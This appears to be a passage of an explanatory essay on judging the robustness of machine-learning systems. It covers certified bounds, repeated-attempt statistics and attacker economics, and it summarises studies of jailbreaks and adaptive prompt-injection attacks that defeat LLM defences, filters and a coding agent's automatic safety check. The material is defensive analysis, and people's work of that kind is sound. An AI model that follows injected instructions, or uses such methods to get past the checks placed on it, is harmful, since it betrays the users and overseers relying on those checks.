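Randomised smoothing gives a provable lower bound without measuring slopes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a new one around it. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up pB. No change to the input smaller than R can then alter the result:

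R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The guarantee works because the cloud of noisy copies moves with the input. If an attacker moves the input slightly, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest, and found that its share of the vote after a move of distance d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.4 could reduce the vote from 90% to about 68%, which is still a majority. The guarantee ends at 0.64, where the vote could fall to 50%.

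The proof covers every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It makes no assumptions about the original classifier, so gradient masking can't invalidate it. In practice the evaluator has to use a cautious estimate of pA from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The table gives the best result for each distance.

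| Distance covered | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with a guarantee | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These distances are small. A distance of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. It doesn't let the attacker brighten a whole photograph by even one step, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and raising each by one step moves the image a distance of about 1.5. Nobody would notice that change, but it is well outside the guarantee of 0.64. The classifier might still label the image correctly, but the certificate doesn't ensure it.

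A fraudster has even less reason to stay within a fixed distance, because the payment doesn't have to resemble an original one as long as the money arrives. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the attacker only needs a program that still does its damage. They consider distance limits unrealistic but useful, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

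A certificate therefore only partly separates the system from the attacker. It doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge or skill, because the proof covers every method, but someone still has to specify what the attacker can change. A useful certificate for the bank might cover any change to the amount, time and merchant but not to the history figures, so it would no longer apply if fraudsters learned to manipulate that history.

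### Repeated attempts

Most systems have no certificate, so assessors rely on measured success rates. Those rates mean little without the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and about 87% after 100. Two teams that report 2% and 87% may have tested the same system in the same way but stopped after different numbers of attempts.

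The formula fails if some targets are easier than others. The rows below all describe a 2% average success rate on the first try.

| How the 2% arises | Targets that fall within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every target has a 2% chance on each try | 87% |
| Half the targets have a 4% chance, the rest none | 49% |
| One target in 50 always falls, the rest never do | 2% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this effect in an experiment on jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a language model break its developer's rules. They tested two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, with 100 forbidden requests at 49 levels of randomness, collecting 49 answers to every request at each level. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers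 rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

Independence also fails if the tries are copies of each other. Zorz (2026) warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may contain one attack many times over, and reported that training on more prompt injections had left AI agents easier to hijack. A thousand variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. The defender can also end the tries early, for instance by blocking a card after three refusals. In both cases the formula's figure can be too high, but it can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each refusal does better on later tries.

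### What a success rate measures

Comparisons of published success rates often leave out the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the second produced a single answer. If each answer had even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent answers would be 98%, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

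They also tested the effect of simply repeating requests. An earlier study had reported that one Llama 2 model complied with 31% of 160 supposedly forbidden requests at the first attempt, and that the best jailbreak raised this to 88% with about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered requests 50 times at a very random setting, the model complied with 83%. They used a different program to judge success, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little beyond repetition.

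Errors by the judging program can make two equally robust systems appear different. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer. The rule that a measured rate is a lower bound also does not always hold, because a judge that counts failures as successes can push the measured rate above the true rate.

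Some tests don't measure the intended harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that the earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. They recommend that testers state what counts as success, which attack goals the test represents and what resources the attacker has. A success rate has no clear meaning without these details, most of which describe the attacker.

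### Recent tests of language models

The largest recent demonstration of adaptive testing is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences for language models, some against jailbreaking and some against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

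In all their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes text, scores the system's response and uses the most promising attempts to write new ones. For prompt injection, the team mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as messaging and booking travel while reading text that an attacker may have altered. They chose 80 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

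Two of the defences remind the model which instructions to trust, either by marking parts of the text or by repeating the user's request. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Of four filters that screen for suspicious text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The search program had access to the filter's confidence score in these tests, which an outsider might not have.

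Tests of a defence called MELON bear directly on Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attack developed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacking program full details of the design, the rate rose to 95%, so secrecy had stopped only some of the attacks.

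The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they beat all 40 challenges. In a selected subset, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a large group with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

Few submissions worked. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models tested. These rates are a poor guide to robustness, because competitors chose what to submit and could earn money by shortening an attack that already worked. For five of the six models, the success rate was higher with one of the filters than with no defence, probably because of who took part and how often they resubmitted a winning text, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

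The jump from 1% to 95% also reflects two changes, since the adaptive attacker had a method fitted to the defence and many more tries. A capable attacker would have both, so the combined figure is useful for assessing the worst case. It doesn't show how well the defence would hold against a dishonest merchant who can submit only three case files.

Companies' own figures for newer models look much better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as a web page. The risk from the remaining 2.87% depends on why those attacks succeeded. If each try independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed about 95% of the time. If a few attacks in the test set always work, an attacker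 who knows one of them needs only one try.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has had a similar test. Its auto mode replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack specifically for this agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

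Both results can be right. With no successes in 720 independent runs, a tester could be 95% confident that the true success rate for such runs was below about 0.4%. But there were only 72 different scenarios, so the limit for new scenarios of the same kind is about 4%. Neither limit applies to Rehberger's attack, which worked differently from anything in the set. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust.

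### Using worst-case results to decide spending

Critics object that an organisation can't use worst-case tests to decide where to spend its money. If a strong enough attacker breaks almost everything, almost every system gets the same bad result. The tests also don't measure how often attacks happen. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, had again put prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. A bank that followed the ranking might spend heavily on an attack it rarely faces.

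The bank's two AI systems show how much the objection matters. Suppose expert testers defeat the fraud detector in 90% of attempts and the investigators' assistant in 95%. Judged by success rate alone, the assistant is the greater risk. But if a successful attack costs €2 million at the detector and €20,000 at the assistant, the expected losses per attack are €1.8 million and €19,000, which makes the detector by far the greater risk. If the detector faces one serious attack in ten years and the assistant faces 100 a year, the expected annual losses are €180,000 and €1.9 million, and the assistant is again the greater risk. A worst-case test supplies only the success rates. The bank can estimate much of the harm from facts about its own systems, but to estimate how often each system will be attacked, it must forecast attackers' behaviour.

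Worst-case results are still enough for some decisions. If two measures against the same attack cost the same, the bank should prefer the one that leaves a smaller expected loss per attack, however often the attack occurs, provided that the choice doesn't change that frequency. If every available filter fails in tests, the bank can limit the harm instead, for instance by not giving the assistant the power to approve payments, which protects the bank even if the next injection succeeds.

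Testers can also assume a more limited attacker. Carlini and colleagues say the purpose should shape the evaluation, and that a spam filter whose model outsiders can't reach needs a very different test from a self-driving car's vision system. A bank whose controls limit each card to 50 payments could set the same limit for its testers, and the result would be closer to the success rate used in the basic formula.

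The objection remains strongest for cheap, imperfect defences. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still recommend filters as part of a defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Such a filter gets almost no credit if it is tested only against the strongest attacker. To judge the filter's value, the bank needs to know how many of its attackers are unsophisticated.

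## Starting from the attackers a system is likely to meet

A filter that stops only unsophisticated attackers is very useful to a bank that rarely faces any other kind. Some security researchers therefore begin an assessment with the potential attackers, asking who would gain from an attack, what it would cost, and whether there is an easier way to get the same result. They give the lowest priority to attacks that would lose money or have a much simpler substitute, even if those attacks work perfectly in a laboratory.

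### Attacks that don't pay

Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users never face a determined attacker. He counts two billion users, who would outnumber even two million attackers by 1,000 to one. The traditional advice to block every possible attack therefore can't be right for everyone, because it assumes an attacker who will keep trying until something works. Like worst-case testing, this advice undervalues partial defences, and it offers no basis for deciding which attack to block first.

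For attackers who want money, Herley proposes a simple condition:

average gain per attack − cost per attack > 0

The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley argues that turning access into money is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

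Finding victims is also expensive unless the attacker can automate the whole attack. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Such signs are rare, so most worthwhile victims escape. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. This may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

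*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) applies the same reasoning to individual attacks on fraud detectors and similar models. It defines the attacker's utility as the gain from an altered input minus the cost of altering it, and assumes that the attacker goes ahead only if this utility reaches some minimum. If making a stolen card's activity look normal costs €300, a €2,000 fraud is worth attempting but a €200 one isn't. In the paper's experiments, defences that treated every fraud as equally important could leave a model weaker against attackers who took the value of each fraud into account.

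Their method also partly addresses the complaint that nobody can observe an attacker's skill or budget. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs. The bank would still have to revise the bound whenever a new tool made attacks cheaper.

### Easier routes to the same result

An attack can be worthwhile and still unlikely, because the attacker has a better option. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument about a popular example, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Designing the alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual software. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Carmakers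 have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes that no human could detect, and found no convincing example. Spammers and people who stream films illegally can make large, obvious changes. Someone who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that fools both over patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

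The attacker's easiest route can also matter more than the choice of model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports the minimum cost of getting a phishing page past several kinds of detector. The median was 2 on the study's cost scale, and a more accurate detector did not raise it. Doubling the cost of surface changes raised the median to 4, while changing the cost of altering a site's infrastructure had no effect, because attackers didn't need to alter it. A team that replaced its model but left the easy changes available would have gained almost nothing against these attacks.

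### Threat models that include costs

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) turned these points into a method. The title refers to the gradient-based searches that researchers use to fool models. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that practitioners give such attacks low priority because security is an economic matter for both attackers and defenders. A defence can make an attack more expensive but not impossible.

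First, they want a threat model to state precisely what the attacker knows about each component of the system, and what the attacker can read or change there. The AI model is only one of those components, and an attacker has to get past the others as well. The usual labels are too vague to describe what an attacker knows. In their survey of research papers, they found a "white-box" attacker who lacked the training data and a "grey-box" attacker with almost the same knowledge. They would replace the labels with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component. For example, a fraudster might have zero knowledge of a bank's model but perfect knowledge of the complaints form that supplies its training labels.

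Their second demand is that every threat model include costs for both sides, which they work through in three steps:

1. Compare the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost. A high benefit at a low cost makes an attack very likely, and a low benefit at a high cost makes it unlikely.
2. Combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, and build the countermeasure only if it is worth the price.

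This is close to the basic formula, except that the probability of attack comes from an estimate of the attacker's finances instead of a separate score. The steps use only "high" and "low", so they settle the extreme cases easily. A high risk with an expensive countermeasure gets a "maybe", and the bank would need actual figures to decide.

The number of queries sent to a model can be a poor measure of the resources an attack takes. In a survey of 88 papers on attacks and defences, Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27% didn't mention those resources, and many of the rest measured them by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues tested that measure on a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries but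 finished on day 12. The winners used fewer queries but may have spent more time, up to 84 person-days against up to 12, although nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. The scoring also rewarded contestants for using few queries, which a real phisher might not care about.

Query counts also don't show how much computation an attack uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on language models by that computation, and finds that larger models strongly deter gradient-based attacks, which use a lot of it, but offer little protection against ready-made prompts, which use little.

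The machine-learning part of an attack is often not the expensive part. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the main expense was building a tool that produces varied attacks without telltale marks. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports a similar finding for crowdsourced fact-checking, where users vote on corrections to posts. In its cost model, an attacker who manipulates the votes spends orders of magnitude more on maintaining accounts than on training a model or casting votes. The operator of such a site would therefore gain more from raising the cost of fake accounts than from hardening its model.

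The attacker's gain may also differ from the defender's loss. If ransomware gets past a malware detector and the victim pays, the attacker gains the ransom and the victim loses it. But the company that made the detector may lose nothing if its contract excludes liability, so it may have little reason to pay for improvements. Assessors therefore have to state whose losses they are counting.

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that this approach seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. The reviewer wrote that it is reasonable to assume an attacker who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction, but replied that defences against attackers with limited knowledge still deserve study because such attackers are likely in practice. They also said that even state-backed attackers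 don't have unlimited resources, and that researchers who assume otherwise should say so.

### When a robust model pays for itself

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) expresses the defender's side of this reasoning as an equation for when a company should replace an ordinary model with a robust one. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and cost more to train. A company that uses one has these drawbacks whether or not anyone attacks.

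The equation compares the expected cost of errors per prediction:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term covers ordinary inputs and the second covers attacks. The table defines each symbol and shows which side it belongs to. It includes the extra cost of building the robust model, which enters the calculation later.

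| Symbol | Meaning | Side |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy of the ordinary model | System |
| z | Accuracy lost by making the model robust | Mostly system, but larger if the model has to withstand stronger attacks |
| cₙ | Cost of an ordinary error | System |
| cₐ | Cost of an error caused by an attack | Both, because it depends on what the company can lose and what the attacker does with the opening |
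| p | Share of predictions that are attacks | Both, because attackers choose how often to attack but honest traffic also affects the share |
| D | Extra cost of building the robust model, per prediction | System |

Setting the two lines equal and cancelling the common terms gives cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z. The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

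z = p·cₐ·A / [cₙ(1 − p) + p·cₐ]

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. The company can then give up 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the limit rises to 0.095 / (0.99 + 0.1), or about 8.7 points, and a robust model would break even at 86.3% accuracy.

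Two later equations in Raff and colleagues' paper appear to contain misprints. The simplified form of the comparison is missing a z after cₙ, and the version that includes the building cost has a minus sign where there should be a plus. A 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues has the same errors. The results they state for equal costs are still correct and follow from the first equation.

Two of the assumptions make robust models look better than they are. The first is that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite research in which realistic grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the tolerable loss with equal costs falls from 0.95 points to 0.28. The second is that attacks fool the robust model no more often than ordinary inputs do. If half of the attacks fooled it, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeded, the tolerable loss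 would be about 0.5 points.

The cost of ordinary errors is a bigger problem. With a single accuracy figure, a blocked honest payment and a missed fraud count as the same kind of mistake, and with a single cₙ, the thousandth blocked customer costs no more than the first. A bank whose detector was wrong about one payment in seven would lose customers quickly, so the 8.7-point limit is probably too generous.

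### What the building cost adds

With equal error costs c, the robust model is worthwhile only if

D < c(pA − z)

If z is greater than pA, the right side is negative and a robust model isn't worth building, even if it costs nothing. Otherwise, whether it is worth building depends heavily on how many predictions it will make. Raff and colleagues cite estimates that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a company has to repeat that computation each time it retrains.

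Suppose the bank screens 50 million payments a year, each error costs €20, and the robust model is half a percentage point less accurate. With the same 95% accuracy for the ordinary model and 1% of payments being attacks, the robust model saves €20 × (0.0095 − 0.005) = €0.09 per payment. If ordinary training costs €500 a week and robust training costs 100 times as much, the extra cost is about €2.6 million a year, or €0.05 per payment, so the bank should build the robust model. A smaller bank with 10 million payments a year would pay an extra €0.26 per payment for the same €0.09 benefit, so it should not build the robust model, even though it faces the same attackers at the same rate.

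Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They also say that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their equation implies the opposite. The robust model starts from the ordinary model's accuracy, A, and loses some of it, so the saving pA − z grows as A rises.

### Nine combinations of attack and knowledge

To estimate the values for typical companies, Raff and colleagues combine three types of attack with three levels of knowledge and give each of the nine combinations one of four verdicts. A "realistic" attack could well succeed, and a robust model would be an important defence against it. A "solvable" attack could happen, but other tools deal with it well. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company has been negligent. An "impractical" attack requires so much information that it would cost the attacker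 too much.

| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model stealing and extracting data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

The white-box column follows from the argument about easier routes. Someone with full knowledge of a company's models and data has probably already broken into its computers, and can do more damage directly. For example, an attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter a scan so that a model misreads it, but altering the medical record would be much simpler.

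Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic partly because tests have often found it ineffective and partly because companies can protect their data. They suggest attaching a digital signature to each record and its label, so that later tampering is obvious, and keeping old versions to restore. These measures would protect the bank's stored data but not its complaints process, because a signature on a false complaint proves only that nobody changed it afterwards.

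For attackers who want people's data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the answers. An attacker attempting evasion needs only to submit inputs and see the results, which many companies let anyone do. Even against evasion, they suggest first trying cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules or retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working.

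### Two cases that don't fit the verdicts

Raff and colleagues then examine eight publicised attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In two of the evasion cases, they recommend nearly the opposite of what the table suggests.

The first is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers used deepfakes to make stolen photographs move like live faces, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues class this as black-box evasion, for which the table lists a robust model as an important defence. But they recommend fingerprints or, better, in-person registration with a cryptographic key for signing invoices. Either would have made the fraud much harder, even with the same face-recognition model.

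The second example concerns Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. To prevent false alarms, it also had a list of features found in harmless programs. Outside researchers reverse-engineered the software, found the list and added text from it to malicious files, which the product then marked as safe. They disclosed the attack to the company, and criminals may never have used it. Raff and colleagues classify it as white-box evasion, which the table lists as impractical, yet they conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable defences.

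The table is wrong about Cylance because it assumes that full knowledge is hard to get. Anyone could get a copy of the antivirus software, just as anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. Raff and colleagues recognise this when they discuss the cases, saying that robust models help most after a data theft or when users can take a deployed model apart. Their discussion is a better guide than the table because it points the assessor to how an attacker would get the information.

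### How much weight the verdicts can bear

The paper states that the entries in its table, such as "low" or "medium" for the share of attacks, are its authors' judgements. They didn't measure the share for any company or ask other experts to fill in the table independently. The equation is sound once corrected, but the advice to most companies depends on p being small, and the evidence for that is mainly that few attacks are on record.

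Records may be few because attacks are rare, but also because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake by the model and companies have little reason to publicise one. Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks in real phishing pages, but could not rule out that some attackers had used gradients. Attackers may also have had too little to gain so far. Raff and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect attacks on models to become the cheapest option eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they advise including robustness in long-term plans.

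Model stealing shows how such a judgement can become outdated. Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would steal a model when building one is easier, and note that a published attack on a translation service copied only one of thousands of language pairs. But according to ISACA's *Combating the Threat of Adversarial Machine Learning to AI Driven Cybersecurity*, OpenAI found evidence in late 2024 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' answers without permission to train a smaller competitor. If the allegation is right, even an incomplete copy was worth making. Differential privacy would be of limited use against this, because it protects individual records rather than the general skill a competitor wants.

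The verdicts also describe an average company, a qualification that Raff and colleagues added after the 2023 preprint, so they are a poor guide for an unusually valuable target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who has to work on each victim individually needs victims whose value is visible and far above average. This protects most internet users but directs skilled attackers towards organisations such as banks. Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their general advice for banks (including the one in the example), governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They advise these organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model, make the models at highest risk robust, and change the surrounding procedures where that is cheaper.

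Their best answer to the uncertainty about p is to measure it. They recommend that every company have people thoroughly check a random sample of its predictions, which puts a statistical upper limit on the share of attacks. If the bank checks 300 random payments and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of payments. With equal error costs and 95% accuracy, it can then reject any robust model that loses more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

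The audit has to be much larger if attacks are rare but very harmful. If each successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the bank can reject the same model only if it knows that attacks make up less than about 0.001% of payments. To know that, it would have to check about 300,000 payments and find no attacks. The checkers also have to be able to recognise an attack, so the bank should wait until customers have had time to complain before it counts a payment as genuine. Even a perfect audit measures attacks only during the period it samples.

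## Rating a system by the class of attacker it can withstand

Assessors can estimate how much effort a successful attack would take even when they can't tell how often attackers will try. They can then give the system a rating such as "withstands a lone professional with a few weeks to spare, but not an organised gang". This rating doesn't depend on the probability of attack, so organisations with different enemies can use the same rating and each decide whether it is high enough.

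### The effort an attack takes

Security engineers call this effort the work factor. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it as a design principle in 1975, saying that a defence should make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators who certify IT products under an international standard, includes a simple calculation of the work factor. Users of a computer system choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case the number has four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth failure but resets its count every five minutes, so the attacker can make one guess a minute without triggering the lock, and the average search takes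 about 42 hours.

Without the lock, a device that entered one guess a second would finish in 42 minutes, so this simple defence makes the attack take 60 times as long. However, the lock seems to apply to the terminal, not the account. If so, ten accomplices at ten terminals could finish in about four hours.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, applied the work factor to machine learning after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. The researchers therefore recommend a kind of lockout, in which someone who submits several suspicious inputs can no longer have inputs processed or see the results.

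They also recommend inputs that are hard to forge. Someone who uploads a picture to an online service can change every pixel, but fooling a camera requires making a physical object or projecting an image, which takes equipment or specialist knowledge. Fooling a system that uses video is harder still. In their experiments, an object that fooled the model in one frame often failed in the next, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning. For the bank, the figures from card history are the hardest inputs to forge, although in the simulations by Lunghi and colleagues they hindered the attacker against only one of the two detectors.

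### Five factors in the Common Criteria

Hours of guessing are easy to count, but most attacks also take skill, information and equipment, which have no common unit. The Common Criteria convert each of these, along with time, into points, and the total is the attack potential an attacker needs.

Suppose the bank puts a copy of its fraud detector in its phone app. An attacker wants to extract the model and use it to design payments that will get past the detector. The table gives the official range for each factor and an invented score for this attack.

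| Factor | Official range | Attack on the bank's app | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two months | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | A document that the bank shares with suppliers in confidence | 3 |
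| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month of access, or 100 copies of the product) | Unlimited, on the attacker's own phone | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) | Specially written attack software | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

The bank's weekly retraining doesn't close the window of opportunity, since each new model is so much like the last. The total then determines the rating:

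| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attacker who can carry it out | Strongest attacker the product withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

If no easier attack works, the app withstands a Moderate attacker, but only just, since a total of 19 would put it one class lower. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies, so a rating this close to a boundary deserves little confidence.

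The manual scores even its own example loosely. It gives 1 point to the attack on the pass number because the attack takes more than a day but less than a week. But it also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which should add another point. By the manual's own definition, easy access lasts less than a day, and the guessing takes 42 hours, so the access is actually moderate. That is worth 4 points and brings the total to 5. The manual also places a total of 1 below the Basic class, although the table starts that class at 0. None of this changes the result, because even the weakest attackers can carry out an attack worth 1, 2 or 5 points.

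Evaluators add the points because the factors can replace one another. An expert may finish in a week what takes an amateur months, and better equipment can save time for both. Evaluators are supposed to score the combination with the lowest total. FRAME multiplies its factors instead, so a single missing condition rules an attack out. The Common Criteria handle that case with a special value, "none", for the window of opportunity. If a system changes its secret key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the attack fails however skilled the attacker is.

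The time scale stops at six months. An attack that takes seven months and one that takes ten years both score 19, so a product protected only by the time an attack takes can't be rated above Enhanced-Basic.

Motivation doesn't appear in the table. According to the Common Criteria manual, evaluators can infer that a highly motivated attacker will attack and an unmotivated one won't, but it is hard to derive a probability from levels of motivation in between. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they choose which class of attacker the product should withstand. The evaluators then look for attacks and test the doubtful ones. If a developer claims resistance to High attackers and a 21-point attack works, the product fails the evaluation.

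A product can pass with known weaknesses if only a stronger attacker could exploit them. The evaluators report these as residual vulnerabilities. They may have scored each weakness separately, although an attacker can use one to make another easier to exploit.

Smartcard evaluators give each attack two scores, one for finding it and one for repeating it on another card. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compared the general and smartcard scales and pointed out that an attack that spreads to many connected devices is catastrophic. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also separates the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of repeating it. The distinction matters for the bank's app because only the first group of fraudsters needs the expert's two months. If that group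 sells its software with instructions, the next group may need a day.

### RAND's levels for model weights

The most influential rating of this kind for AI covers only the theft of a model's weights, the parameters it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OCs), in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

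| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
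| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

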